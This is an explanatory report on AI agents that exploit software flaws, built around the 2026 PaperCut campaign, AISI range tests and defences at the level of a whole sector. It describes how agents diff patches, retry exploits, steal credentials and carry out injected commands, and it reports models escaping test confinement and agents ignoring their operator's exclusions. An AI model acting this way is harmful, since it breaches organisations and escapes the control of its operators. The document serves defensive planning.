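# Defending a whole sector against AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities

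## How AI agents break into systems and who has to respond

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. By late 2026 criminals, state hacking groups and security testers were using such agents to break into computer networks, sometimes with almost no human direction. Responsibility for defence is split between each organisation that owns a network and its sector as a whole, meaning a country's banks, hospitals or schools together with their suppliers, regulators and trade associations.

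### The basic terms

Suppose a school has a print server, a machine that queues and charges for print jobs. Years ago somebody made it reachable from the internet so staff could print from home, and nobody has updated it since. Its software contains a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. This one lets a stranger run commands on the server without a password. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw, and a patch is a software update that removes it.

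A flaw is a zero-day as long as no patch exists. Once the maker issues a fix, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls it an n-day. The glossary in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* adds that attacks on known flaws depend on finding systems nobody has updated. The change from zero-day to n-day can take days. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* reports that attackers were already using two zero-days in the print-management product PaperCut when its maker first warned customers on 27 August 2026. The Canadian government's Cyber Centre listed the emergency patches under 28 August in its *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026).

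A patch doesn't protect the school until somebody installs it. The school's exposure window runs from the first working exploit until the school is protected. Releasing the patch may raise the risk for a while, since anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what the software maker changed.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) contrasts agents with older hacking tools. A conventional scanner or exploit kit has a set of possible actions that can be listed in advance, and a trained person points it at a target and interprets the output. An agent chooses its next action based on what it has just observed. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent takes in the task, retrieves what it needs, reasons, plans, selects an action, executes it, observes the result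 and reflects before starting again, though simple agents skip some of these steps. If an exploit fails because the target runs an unexpected software version, a conventional tool stops and a person has to work out why, whereas an agent can read the error message and rewrite the exploit.

How much an agent does alone is partly a design choice. Shahriar and colleagues grade systems from those that only make recommendations to those that plan and act from end to end, and they note that a cautious assistant and a fully autonomous attacker may run on the same model. The two differ in whether a person has to approve each action and in the software around the model. An agentic offensive framework is software that directs one or more agents through an intrusion, and developers often wrote such frameworks for authorised testing.

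### An intrusion, stage by stage

Practitioners break an intrusion into stages. Five matter most to a defender: finding targets, gaining entry, stealing credentials, moving through the network, and taking data or causing damage. The NCSC compared the AI frameworks attackers now have with human attackers who lack them. It found that the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). They exploit no new kinds of weakness and use tools a typical attacker could already get. They therefore mostly save attackers labour, and how much they save differs by stage.

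Finding targets was largely automatic before AI. Commercial services catalogue the machines that answer on the internet, often with the software each one runs, but attackers lacked the time to go through the results. An agent can look up the known flaws of every product on the list and follow the dull leads that a person would skip. NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected programming interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. Human crews have to choose their victims because every intrusion takes someone's time, whereas Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect agents to pursue thousands of targets at once and tailor the attack to each. None of this helps an agent attack a machine it cannot reach, so if the school takes its print server off the public internet,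 an outsider has to find some other way in.

Attackers get into a system by exploiting a software flaw, logging in with a stolen password or tricking a member of staff. Agents speed up all three, including the work of turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit. In May 2025 NCSC already put the time between disclosure and exploitation at days and expected AI to reduce it further. Preparation of this kind is also the best-documented form of actual misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware, and about 65% had used it to disguise files or code. Patching a flaw stops exploits of it whether an agent or a person wrote them,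 but an agent can try another approach immediately and for very little money.

Once inside, the intruder looks for credentials, which are the passwords, keys and login tokens that computers keep in memory and in files. Even minor machines, such as print servers, can hold valuable ones. According to GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, self-hosted versions of PaperCut run by default with the highest privileges on Windows and usually connect to the organisation's central directory of accounts. An agent can keep trying each credential on every system it can see and track which ones worked. It gains much less where a login also requires a passkey or a second factor, or where the stolen account only has permission to manage printers.

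Moving from the first machine to more important ones, which security staff call lateral movement, used to require the most judgement. In Guru and colleagues' data, only 54 of the 832 banned accounts (6.5%) used AI for it. The data covers one company's users and stops in March 2026, and even within that year the accounts were shifting towards work inside networks. AI has since gone further in laboratory tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes tests on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. Two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, compromised a well-secured range in every completed run without human help, although AISI had planted no route through it. The median cost for the newer model was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

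Nobody was defending that range, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. These are large gaps in the test, because barriers between parts of a network, and people watching them, are most useful at this stage. An agent that tries everything also leaves many traces. NCSC finds the current frameworks easy to detect for that reason, but warns that later ones may prioritize stealth.

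The last stage is theft or damage. Intruders copy data out, encrypt it and demand a ransom, or disrupt whatever the network controls. Agents can sort files on the spot and send out only the valuable ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which found that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 extracted data four times as quickly as a year before. They take this as a sign of AI speed, but the figure covers attacks in general, so AI's share of the change is unclear. A clearer case is JadePuffer, of July 2026, which Happe and colleagues call the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model. Backups help whether a person or an agent encrypted the originals. A school with a tested copy of its records, kept out of the intruder's reach, can restore them without paying, though it may lose several days and some privacy.

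### Three sources of intrusion

Most discussion concerns criminals and states that use agents on purpose. In the best-known early case, in September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations. It judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that agents carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. Attackers with fewer resources use the same tools. NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available frameworks combined with either illegal resellers of model access or cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision.

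An agent can also break into a stranger's system without anyone wanting it to. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Such an intrusion may look like any other to the system's owner, but the remedy is different because the people running the agent are willing to stop it and the failure lies in how they confined it.

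In other cases the agent belongs to the victim. Organisations now give agents access to email, files and internal systems, but language models do not reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from instructions in the material they read. An outsider can therefore hide commands in a web page, document or message, a technique called indirect prompt injection. If the school's office assistant reads a parent's email containing such a command, it may carry out the command with the school's permissions. The outsider has then skipped most of the stages above, because the agent was already inside and held valid credentials. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, attackers used their targets' own agents to manage the theft of data. NCSC guidance, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, recommends that organisations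 monitor what their agents do across connected systems and plan for misuse and loss of control.

### Why one organisation's defence is not enough

Organisations in a sector tend to buy the same software, so a flaw in a common product exposes all of its users in the same week. In the PaperCut campaign, a single attacker's agents got into 395 identified organisations. Shared suppliers create a similar risk. A company that manages computers for fifty schools has administrator access to all of them, and no precaution a school takes can secure the company's own network.

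The sector also has weak members, and they matter more when attackers can try many targets with little effort. Suppose that 400 schools run the same print server and that each has a 99% chance of patching it in time, independently of the others. On average, four schools remain exposed. An attacker with time for ten random targets has roughly a 10% chance of hitting at least one of them. With the schools' security unchanged, an attacker whose agents try all 400 has a 98% chance of finding at least one exposed school, and will find every school that is exposed. Real sectors are less uniform, and in 2025 the NCSC forecast a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. A breach at a weak member can spread to others, because members trust each other's email, exchange data and sometimes connect their networks.

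A worm or botnet repeats the same procedure on every machine, so defenders can use a signature from the first victim to protect the rest with little extra work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that this defence is less effective against AI agents that adapt at each step. They add that the bodies through which defenders exchange warnings mostly serve a single industry or country, while one campaign may hit many industries and countries.

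### Who can act, and by what means

Software makers can fix a flaw for all their customers, but they usually cannot install the patch on a server that a customer runs. Network owners have to do that, and they also decide which of their systems can be reached from the internet and watch for intruders. AI companies see the requests sent to their models. Anthropic, for example, blocks some requests outright, such as those for ransomware development, and sends riskier work that defenders also need through a programme that checks who is asking, called vetted access. AI companies cannot see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, and each sees only part of the work when an attacker divides it among several providers.

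Sector bodies (regulators, trade associations and information-sharing centres) can find out which members run which products, pass on warnings and pool money for members who could not pay alone. Governments can set legal duties, fund work that no firm would fund for itself, and pursue attackers. Under ordinary arrangements, neither can remotely patch an individual organisation's systems, such as a school's print server.

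Their measures fall into three groups. Baseline practice is the security expected of every organisation, whoever attacks it: prompt patching, strong logins, few machines open to the internet, and tested backups. Governments put it first. The UK government recommends the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to a summary of its open letter by techUK, a British trade association. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, calls effective security controls the best defence. Britain's NCSC thinks good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The practice is becoming more demanding, since the same agency now wants internet-facing systems patched within hours, which a school with one part-time technician cannot do through extra effort alone.

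AI-specific controls target the model, access to it, or behaviour peculiar to agents. They include refusals and monitoring by AI companies, vetted access, decoys (fake systems, files or passwords whose use reveals an intruder) and limits on what an organisation's own agents may do. Developer awareness covers what software developers know and do about these attacks, so that fewer flaws reach customers. New Zealand's agency, for example, suggests that defenders use AI to check their own code before deploying it.

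All three take money and staff time, so what matters is how much protection each adds for what is spent on it. That depends partly on what is already in place, because two controls that stop the same attacks are worth less together than their separate results suggest. A decoy, for example, adds little to a school whose print server is still open to the internet, but may add a good deal to a bank that closed such openings years ago. It also depends on who pays. A software maker's extra week of testing may save thousands of customers an emergency patch, but the maker bears the cost while the customers get most of the benefit.

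## How much of a threat AI agents are now

A regulator setting a deadline for urgent patches has to make assumptions about how fast attackers can exploit a newly announced flaw, what an attack costs, how many of the organisations it regulates one attacker can hit at once, and how skilled that attacker must be. The evidence comes from real attacks, controlled tests and counts of reported incidents, all of which have biases. Investigators can only reconstruct the attacks they discover, so careless attackers are overrepresented. Testers choose their own conditions, which often favour the model. Incident counts lag behind events, and many victims never learn whether an AI agent took part.

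### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented attack, on PaperCut print servers, began on 31 August 2026. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's server since early July, when it was used to attack firewalls and other internet-facing equipment, and later published a detailed timeline. At 14:44 UTC the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, opened an empty workspace and downloaded PaperCut's security advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch. Seventy minutes later, the attacker's AI agents had extracted and compared the two copies and were developing exploits. They also built a practice network containing a vulnerable print server. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, they ran commands on a real server in Australia. By 21:00 they had domain administrator rights there, which means control of the accounts and computers on an organisation's Windows network.

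The attacker launched the full campaign at 08:30 the next morning. Agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. In total, they broke into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Of these servers, 204 (46%) were in education, eight in healthcare and six in finance. GreyNoise attributes this to who buys PaperCut and thinks the attacker broke into any server they could. The low numbers for banks and hospitals are therefore weak evidence that they are safe, since the next flaw may be in a product they all use.

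Breaking into a print server rarely gave the agents control of the network behind it. They harvested credentials from 280 servers and deeper system secrets from 147, but gained domain administrator rights at only 12 organisations, seven of them in education. This took between five and 144 minutes, and seven minutes at one American high school. Some of these networks had never patched two Windows flaws from 2021. Others kept powerful credentials on the print server, or ran PaperCut on the machine that controls the whole network. The attacker left many victims alone for days after the first break-in, so the other 97% of organisations may not have had good internal defences.

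The attacker ran hundreds of agents through Codex, OpenAI's harness (the program that gives a model its tools and lets it run commands). The agents used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so any refusals built into OpenAI's own models did not apply. The attacker's other tools were publicly available hacking software.

The attacker left a directory of working files open to the internet. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* uses them to reconstruct the work in more detail than is usually available. On 1 September the attacker's software was working through 517 targets. It could process 200 at a time and retry the failures for up to 100 rounds. One file sorts 291 failures by cause. In 161 cases the exploit reached its last step but produced no output, and in 60 it ran but could not create an administrator account. Other causes were less common, down to a dozen timeouts.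 The 60 were then divided into cases where Windows had refused permission, cases where the server did not run Windows, and several others, so that the next attempt could address the specific problem. The agents also kept notes on what was finished and what to try next, which let a later session resume where the last one had stopped.

Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly saved labour, since the techniques were familiar. watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* supports this conclusion. It describes an intruder who attacked one of the firm's decoy print servers early on 31 August, about eleven hours before the agents' workspace existed. The first attempt failed because of a bug. The intruder fixed it, came back 52 minutes later, and browsed the files by hand, pausing to read each result. People were already exploiting the flaws, and the agents added the ability to do so at hundreds of organisations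 in two days, including the awkward cases.

A person still directed the campaign, though GreyNoise said in SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* that the overwhelming majority of tasks were autonomous, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". The attacker was not a beginner, since they reused a list from earlier campaigns of countries to avoid. Some caution about the word "compromised" also seems warranted. Hunt.io's *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* (2026) counts 2,165 attempts in the recovered logs and only five confirmed interactive sessions, although 45 victims had live tunnels into their internal networks when the firm captured the files.

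The attacker also told the agents to leave 28 countries alone, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. GreyNoise's country table shows that they still broke into 20 servers in eight of those countries, including nine servers in South Africa. (Russia was not among the eight, although *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) lists it.) GreyNoise is uncertain why the agents deviated. Blackpoint's files show that the exclusions changed during the campaign, which may partly explain it. A later instruction repeats that Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe must stay off new lists, perhaps because the attacker had noticed the deviations. Criminals have long spared certain countries to avoid trouble with the authorities there, but a sector should no longer rely on this.

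### Were the PaperCut flaws zero-days?

Accounts of the campaign disagree on the sequence of events because several attackers used the same two flaws at different times. Converting all the times to UTC makes the sequence clear. The patch dates come from PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), which uses Australian time, which is why some reports date the first patch to 27 August and others to 28 August. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) reports the earliest attack.

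| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | An attacker exploits the flaws at a Huntress customer | Huntress |
| 27 August | PaperCut warns its customers | PaperCut |
| 27 August, 16:10 | First emergency patch | PaperCut |
| 28 August, 10:42 | Second emergency patch | PaperCut |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The AI campaign's workspace opens | GreyNoise |
| 31 August, 18:39 | Agents break into their first real server | GreyNoise |
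| 1 September, 08:22 | Third emergency patch | PaperCut |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Agents launch the mass attack | GreyNoise |

The flaws were zero-days for whoever used them on 26 August, and the Dutch government's advisory (NCSC-NL, 2026) also reports that exploitation came before the patches. For the AI agents they were n-days, because the agents broke into their first victim four days after the first patch and could learn from that patch. The campaign is therefore strong evidence of how quickly agents can exploit a flaw once a fix is published, but no evidence that they find unknown flaws in the wild.

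Many of the victims were less negligent than the term "n-day" suggests. watchTowr's researchers found a way around the first patch on the day it came out. According to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026), customers with only the first or second patch were not fully protected and needed the third, which appeared eight minutes before the mass attack. A school could have patched twice within a day and still been vulnerable. Of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that Huntress tracks, 47% ran version 23 or older, for which PaperCut issued no patch. Their owners had to upgrade or take the server off the public internet, as PaperCut had urged everyone to do.

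### Agents that choose their own flaws

In the PaperCut campaign a person chose which product to attack, but Google has reported a system that made this choice too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November 2026, covers attackers' move from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. The framework that drew the most attention was exploit_agent, which the researchers found on an exposed server belonging to the attackers. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) explains that whenever a widely used web application received a security update, exploit_agent, without human involvement, compared the old code with the new to find the flaw that the update removed, wrote an exploit for it and launched the attack.

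Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. Whether this attack was the first depends on what counts as fully automated. JadePuffer, the ransomware operation run by a language model, dates from July. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, recovered the record of an even earlier session, on 7 May 2026, in which an agent running on a DeepSeek model exploited a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The researchers found no instruction from the operator after the initial task.

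exploit_agent also shows that releasing a patch can itself start an attack. Until now, a small supplier could hope that nobody would bother to study its update. If watching for updates and comparing them with the old code costs almost nothing, attackers have less reason to skip minor products. The finding applies most directly to web applications whose old and new code anyone can obtain, and less to equipment whose software is hard to extract. Evidence from an attacker's server is also more reliable about what a tool did than about how often it worked.

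Google's earlier reports suggest that exploit_agent is part of a trend. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) highlights the example of APT45, a North Korean military group that used AI to test and validate thousands of exploits, though people still chose where to use the results. CyberInsider reports that the next edition described a financially motivated attacker who used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential theft in under six hours. This is close to the pace of the PaperCut campaign, so GreyNoise's timeline is not an outlier.

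Most attackers do not need to write their own scaffolding, the software that lets a model chain the stages of an attack together. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used Claude Code, looked exceptional at the time. Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100 and judged that the group's scaffolding set it apart more than its techniques did. A year after the report, anyone could download scaffolding of that kind. Britain's NCSC names Artex as the framework attracting most attention, followed by Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. According to Martin, the agency thinks the individual names matter little because "different tools come and go" while all of them increase what an attacker can do.

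The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. It was also reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October 2026. If that is right, a freely available framework was enough to get into a large public institution. But one incident can't show how often this happens, and a sector body should not base assumptions on it until it knows more about how the intruders got in and how far they went.

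### What the best models can do in tests

Attackers in these cases mostly used cheap or older models. The best evidence of what stronger models could do is AISI's December test on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the range's well-secured network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model cannot win on this range by spotting a puzzle that the designers left for it, and both models did original security research during the test. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

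In April 2026 the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat a much easier range, a small network with weak defences. Within eight months, the leading models could take over a network that its designers had tried to make secure. A sector body that assumed in its spring plans that AI could not take over a well-secured network unaided would have been wrong by winter. The two ranges differ too much to calculate a rate of improvement. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol is probably a more useful comparison, because both the range and the developer are the same.

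The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, whereas an ordinary customer would meet refusals. For now, the result therefore shows what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards or obtaining an equally strong model without any. This limit will probably weaken, because open-weight models trail the leading ones by only months. The configuration error that gave the models extra access at the start is harder to adjust for. Because of it, the result is stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. The PaperCut campaign is better evidence on entry.

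The absence of defenders from the range matters most. Nobody knows how far the success rate would fall against a competent security team. The empty range is fairly realistic for a small school or clinic with no such team, although the range is better secured. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that the progress of the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

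The $168 is the cost of one run, but an attacker cares about the cost of each success. If only 3% of attempts against real networks ended in full control, about the share in the PaperCut campaign, each success would cost around $5,600. That is still small beside a typical ransom demand. The attacker would also have other expenses, such as servers and laundering the money, and defenders can raise the cost of each success by making more attempts fail.

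### Whether attacks have increased

In September 2026 there was good reason to be sceptical about the threat from AI agents. Software makers were issuing many more patches, but attacks had not risen to match, and most still used old flaws. If AI had made exploits so easy to develop, one would have expected the extra patches to lead to more victims.

This evidence is weaker than it looks on the first point. Attackers do not need to exploit every flaw that somebody fixes. Two flaws in one widely used product gave the PaperCut attacker more victims than one person could handle, so the number of attacks depends more on what attackers can do with access than on the supply of flaws. Victims also take time to notice and report intrusions. The evidence for the second point is stronger, but it concerns the kind of attack, not the number. One would expect a cheap and tireless attacker to use old flaws,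 and the PaperCut agents used Windows flaws that had been public for almost five years. Neglected systems therefore deserve a sector body's attention before exotic threats do.

On 24 November the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. Martin notes that one of the agency's incident handlers and its lead data scientist co-wrote the statement, which suggests that it is based on casework. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the growing threat on weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated and that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. The September and November findings are compatible because most of the rise came after the sceptics did their count.

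It is unclear how large the rise was, and a regulator cannot base a budget on the word "marked". Some of the increase may reflect better recognition, because investigators who know what Artex looks like in a log will identify cases that they would previously have recorded as ordinary hacking. However, the count will also omit quieter attackers. Google's casework and the FBI's warning are consistent with the NCSC's assessment, so it is reasonable to plan for more attacks of this kind in 2027, but there is no basis yet for saying whether there will be 20% more or five times as many.

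### Planning assumptions

A sensible rule is to plan for at least what attackers have already done, and for more when a measure will take a long time to put in place. A patching deadline that starts next month can be based on the PaperCut timeline, but a three-year programme to replace old school servers has to allow for criminals getting models as capable as the ones AISI tested, which could easily happen before it ends. The assumptions below are for the short term, and a sector body should review them every few months. "Confidence" means how well the evidence supports the figure for an ordinary member of a sector.

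| Planning question | Assumption | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | Four hours from starting work on a published patch to the first break-in, and less than a day to a mass attack. Some attacks will come before any patch. | GreyNoise; CyberInsider for a similar case; Huntress on attacks before the patch | High for internet-facing software whose patches anyone can download; lower for other products |
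| Cost per attempt | Under $200 for an attempt to take over a whole network | AISI's December 2026 range test | Low: one range, no defenders and extra starting access. Costs in real attacks are unknown. |
| Simultaneous targets | 200 at a time and more than 500 in one campaign | Blackpoint Cyber | High: the figures come from the attacker's own files |
| Skill needed | One person who can set up agents and direct them, with no expert needed for each victim | SC Media; Blackpoint Cyber; Martin on ready-made frameworks | Medium: the PaperCut attacker had run earlier campaigns, and how well a true beginner would do is unclear |

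## Setting minimum security practice for every organisation

A sector body that accepts those planning assumptions has to turn them into a baseline, a list of measures that every member must have in place whatever its size. A longer list gives better protection to members that follow it, but fewer can. Suppose a strict list would stop 90% of attacks on any school that followed it, but only half of the schools could manage it. A shorter list would stop 70%, and 95% of schools could manage it. If schools that fall short get no protection at all, the strict list stops 45% of attacks across the sector and the shorter one 67%. In reality, a school that completes half of the strict list gets some protection, but the arithmetic is still a reason to start with a short list and add to it later.

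A sector body should usually base its list of minimum practices on an existing general standard rather than write one from scratch. Suppliers and auditors already know the general standards, and a company that manages computers for both schools and clinics would rather pass one assessment than two. The sector body can then review its members' last few dozen intrusions and add the measures that would have stopped most of them early. It should leave out any requirement that nobody can check.

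### The main general standards

The UK government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme is narrow and concrete. Industrial News' *Cyber Essentials raises bar on cyber basics* lists its five controls as firewalls, secure configuration, security update management, user access control and malware protection. Experts from the NCSC and IASME, the company that runs the scheme, revise the requirements every year, according to IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025). The current version, 3.3, took effect on 27 April 2026.

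To get Cyber Essentials certification, an organisation fills in a questionnaire, and an assessor marks it. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of devices. Since April, two lapses have meant automatic failure. IASME's *Important Update* explains that an organisation fails if it leaves multi-factor login off on a cloud service that offers it, even as a paid extra. It also fails if it takes more than 14 days to install a high-risk or critical update, a deadline that TechRadar's *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials’ new rules* describes as newly strict.

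The certificate is cheap, starting at £595 in the price list that accompanies fromIT's *AI attack tools are finding forgotten systems in minutes*. The British firm also sells protection software from £4 per device a month, which would cost a school with 60 computers at least £2,880 a year, but the protection built into Windows can satisfy the standard. Neither price covers the technician's time or replacing machines that no longer get updates, which are likely to be the largest costs on an old network.

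The Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is much broader. Version 2.0, from February 2024, describes 106 outcomes, such as maintaining an inventory of hardware, under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST does not prescribe how to achieve them, sets no deadline for patches and issues no certificates. That suits a bank with a security department, which can set its own targets. A school would first have to turn the outcomes into tasks, and two schools could both follow the framework while doing different things.

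CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, offers a shorter list of priority practices in its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, which it revised in December 2025 to match NIST's six headings. The goals are voluntary and mainly for operators of critical infrastructure, who mostly check for themselves whether they meet them.

New Zealand's ten Minimum Cyber Security Standards cover risk management, staff awareness, knowing one's assets, secure configuration, patching, multi-factor login, least privilege, detection of unusual behaviour, data recovery and response planning. Government agencies must meet them and report on their progress. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends them to organisations in general, and advises defenders to assume that attackers will get in at some point. The standards on detection, recovery and response planning fit that advice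 because they deal with what happens after a break-in.

| Standard | What it requires | Who checks | Cost to a small organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Five technical controls, with fixed rules on updates and cloud logins | An outside assessor, who also tests devices for the Plus level | From £595 at one firm, plus the work |
| NIST framework | 106 outcomes, with no set methods or deadlines | Nobody, unless a customer or regulator insists | Free to use; staff or consultants must turn it into tasks |
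| CISA goals | Priority practices for infrastructure operators | Mostly the operator itself | Free to use, plus the work |
| New Zealand's minimum standards | Ten areas, from risk management to recovery | Government agencies assess themselves and report | Free to use, plus the work |

For a sector of small organisations, Cyber Essentials is probably the best place to start, because its requirements are specific and an outsider checks them. But it recommends backups without requiring them, and it does not require central logging or barriers inside the network. Its 14-day patching deadline is also too long for systems that face the internet. The PaperCut agents launched their mass attack within five days of the first patch, so a school could have met the deadline and still become a victim. A sector body that adopts the standard should also require those three measures and set a shorter deadline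 for internet-facing systems.

### Where each measure interrupts an intrusion

The table maps seven common measures to the five stages of an intrusion. Least privilege means giving each account and program only the permissions its job needs. Network segmentation means dividing a network so that each machine can reach only the systems it needs.

| Measure | Stage it interrupts | Why it holds against a fast, tireless attacker | Where it gives out |
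|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Finding targets | The owner can find and close a forgotten system before an agent does | It stops nothing until somebody acts on it |
| Fewer internet-facing services | Finding targets and gaining entry | An outsider has nothing to connect to | Attackers who come in by email or through a supplier |
| Multi-factor login | Gaining entry and moving through the network | A stolen or guessed password is not enough | Flaws that skip the login, and stolen login tokens |
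| Least privilege | Stealing credentials and moving through the network | The account lacks the permission however many commands the agent sends | Flaws that raise an account's privileges |
| Segmentation | Moving through the network | No route leads to the next machine | Connections that the network needs in order to work |
| Logging | Every stage after entry | More attempts leave more traces | Nobody reads the logs, or reads them too late |
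| Offline backups | Damage | An agent cannot encrypt a copy it cannot reach | Data theft, and copies that nobody has tried to restore |

Some defences leave an attacker a small chance on each try. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing a password on each attempt, 50 attempts give it a 5% chance of success and 5,000 give it more than 99%. Removing a connection or a permission blocks the attempts that depend on it, however many the agent makes. For example, if nothing links the print server to the payroll system, an agent can't use one to reach the other. Measures that rely on the attacker getting bored, such as putting an administrator's login page at an unusual address, lose most of their value against agents.

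The agent's persistence makes logging more useful, but a technician who checks the logs on Monday will learn of Friday's intrusion too late to stop it. In a small organisation, logging mainly helps staff work out afterwards what the intruder took and which passwords to change.

The most direct test of segmentation against an AI attacker comes from Zero Networks, a company that sells it. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test*, reports that the company built a lab of Windows, Linux and macOS systems, deliberately left one machine outside its controls, and set Claude to attack. Claude took over that machine and extracted credentials, then tried 18 attack paths with 23 tools but got no further. In some runs it identified segmentation as the obstacle and stopped.

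Despite the headline, Zero Networks ran the test and reported the results itself, under an Anthropic programme for vetted security work. It also designed the network and could protect every machine but one. Few schools or hospitals could do that, because their old equipment and shared services require exceptions. The test is still decent evidence that stolen credentials don't help an agent much if it has nowhere to use them.

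### Measured effects

Several large datasets compare organisations or accounts that have a particular security measure with those that don't. They mostly cover attacks by humans, because researchers collected the data before AI agents became common.

Multi-factor login has the largest reported effect. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity and estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% where the password had already leaked. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan found a far smaller effect in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), which matched organisations' answers to security questionnaires with their cyber insurance claims. Organisations that used multi-factor login widely were 1.4 times less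 likely to suffer an incident, a reduction of about 29%.

The two results are compatible because Microsoft measured whether attackers got into a given account, while Marsh McLennan measured whether they got into the organisation by any route. An attacker kept out of one account may still find another way in. A sector body should plan with Marsh McLennan's smaller number, since it cares about breached organisations. Hardening, which means switching off unneeded services and tightening settings, had the largest effect in the same data. Organisations that did this were 5.6 times less likely to have an incident.

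Coalition, a cyber insurer that scans its customers' systems from outside, found in its 2024 claims report that policyholders with one type of Cisco firewall device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. Scanning is better than a questionnaire because customers can't overstate their own security. The security company Sophos surveyed 2,974 IT and security staff whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks. Median recovery costs were $3 million where the attackers had also compromised the backups and $375,000 where they had not. The UK government cites a figure of 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls.

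These organisations did not adopt their measures at random, and careful organisations adopt more of them. Suppose that 2% of careful organisations and 6% of careless ones are breached each year, and that some measure has no effect. If 80% of adopters are careful but only 30% of non-adopters are, the breach rate will be 2.8% among adopters and 4.8% among the rest. The useless measure would appear to cut breaches by 42%, which is more than Marsh McLennan found for multi-factor login. The same problem affects the 92% figure, because organisations that apply for a certificate already care about security. Sophos's comparison has a related weakness, since attackers skilled enough to reach the backups may also do more damage elsewhere.

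The measures probably have a substantial effect. Multi-factor login and offline backups block specific steps of an attack in ways that anybody can verify, and selection would have to be extreme to explain all of a fivefold difference. But the percentages should be discounted heavily before they are used in a cost-benefit calculation.

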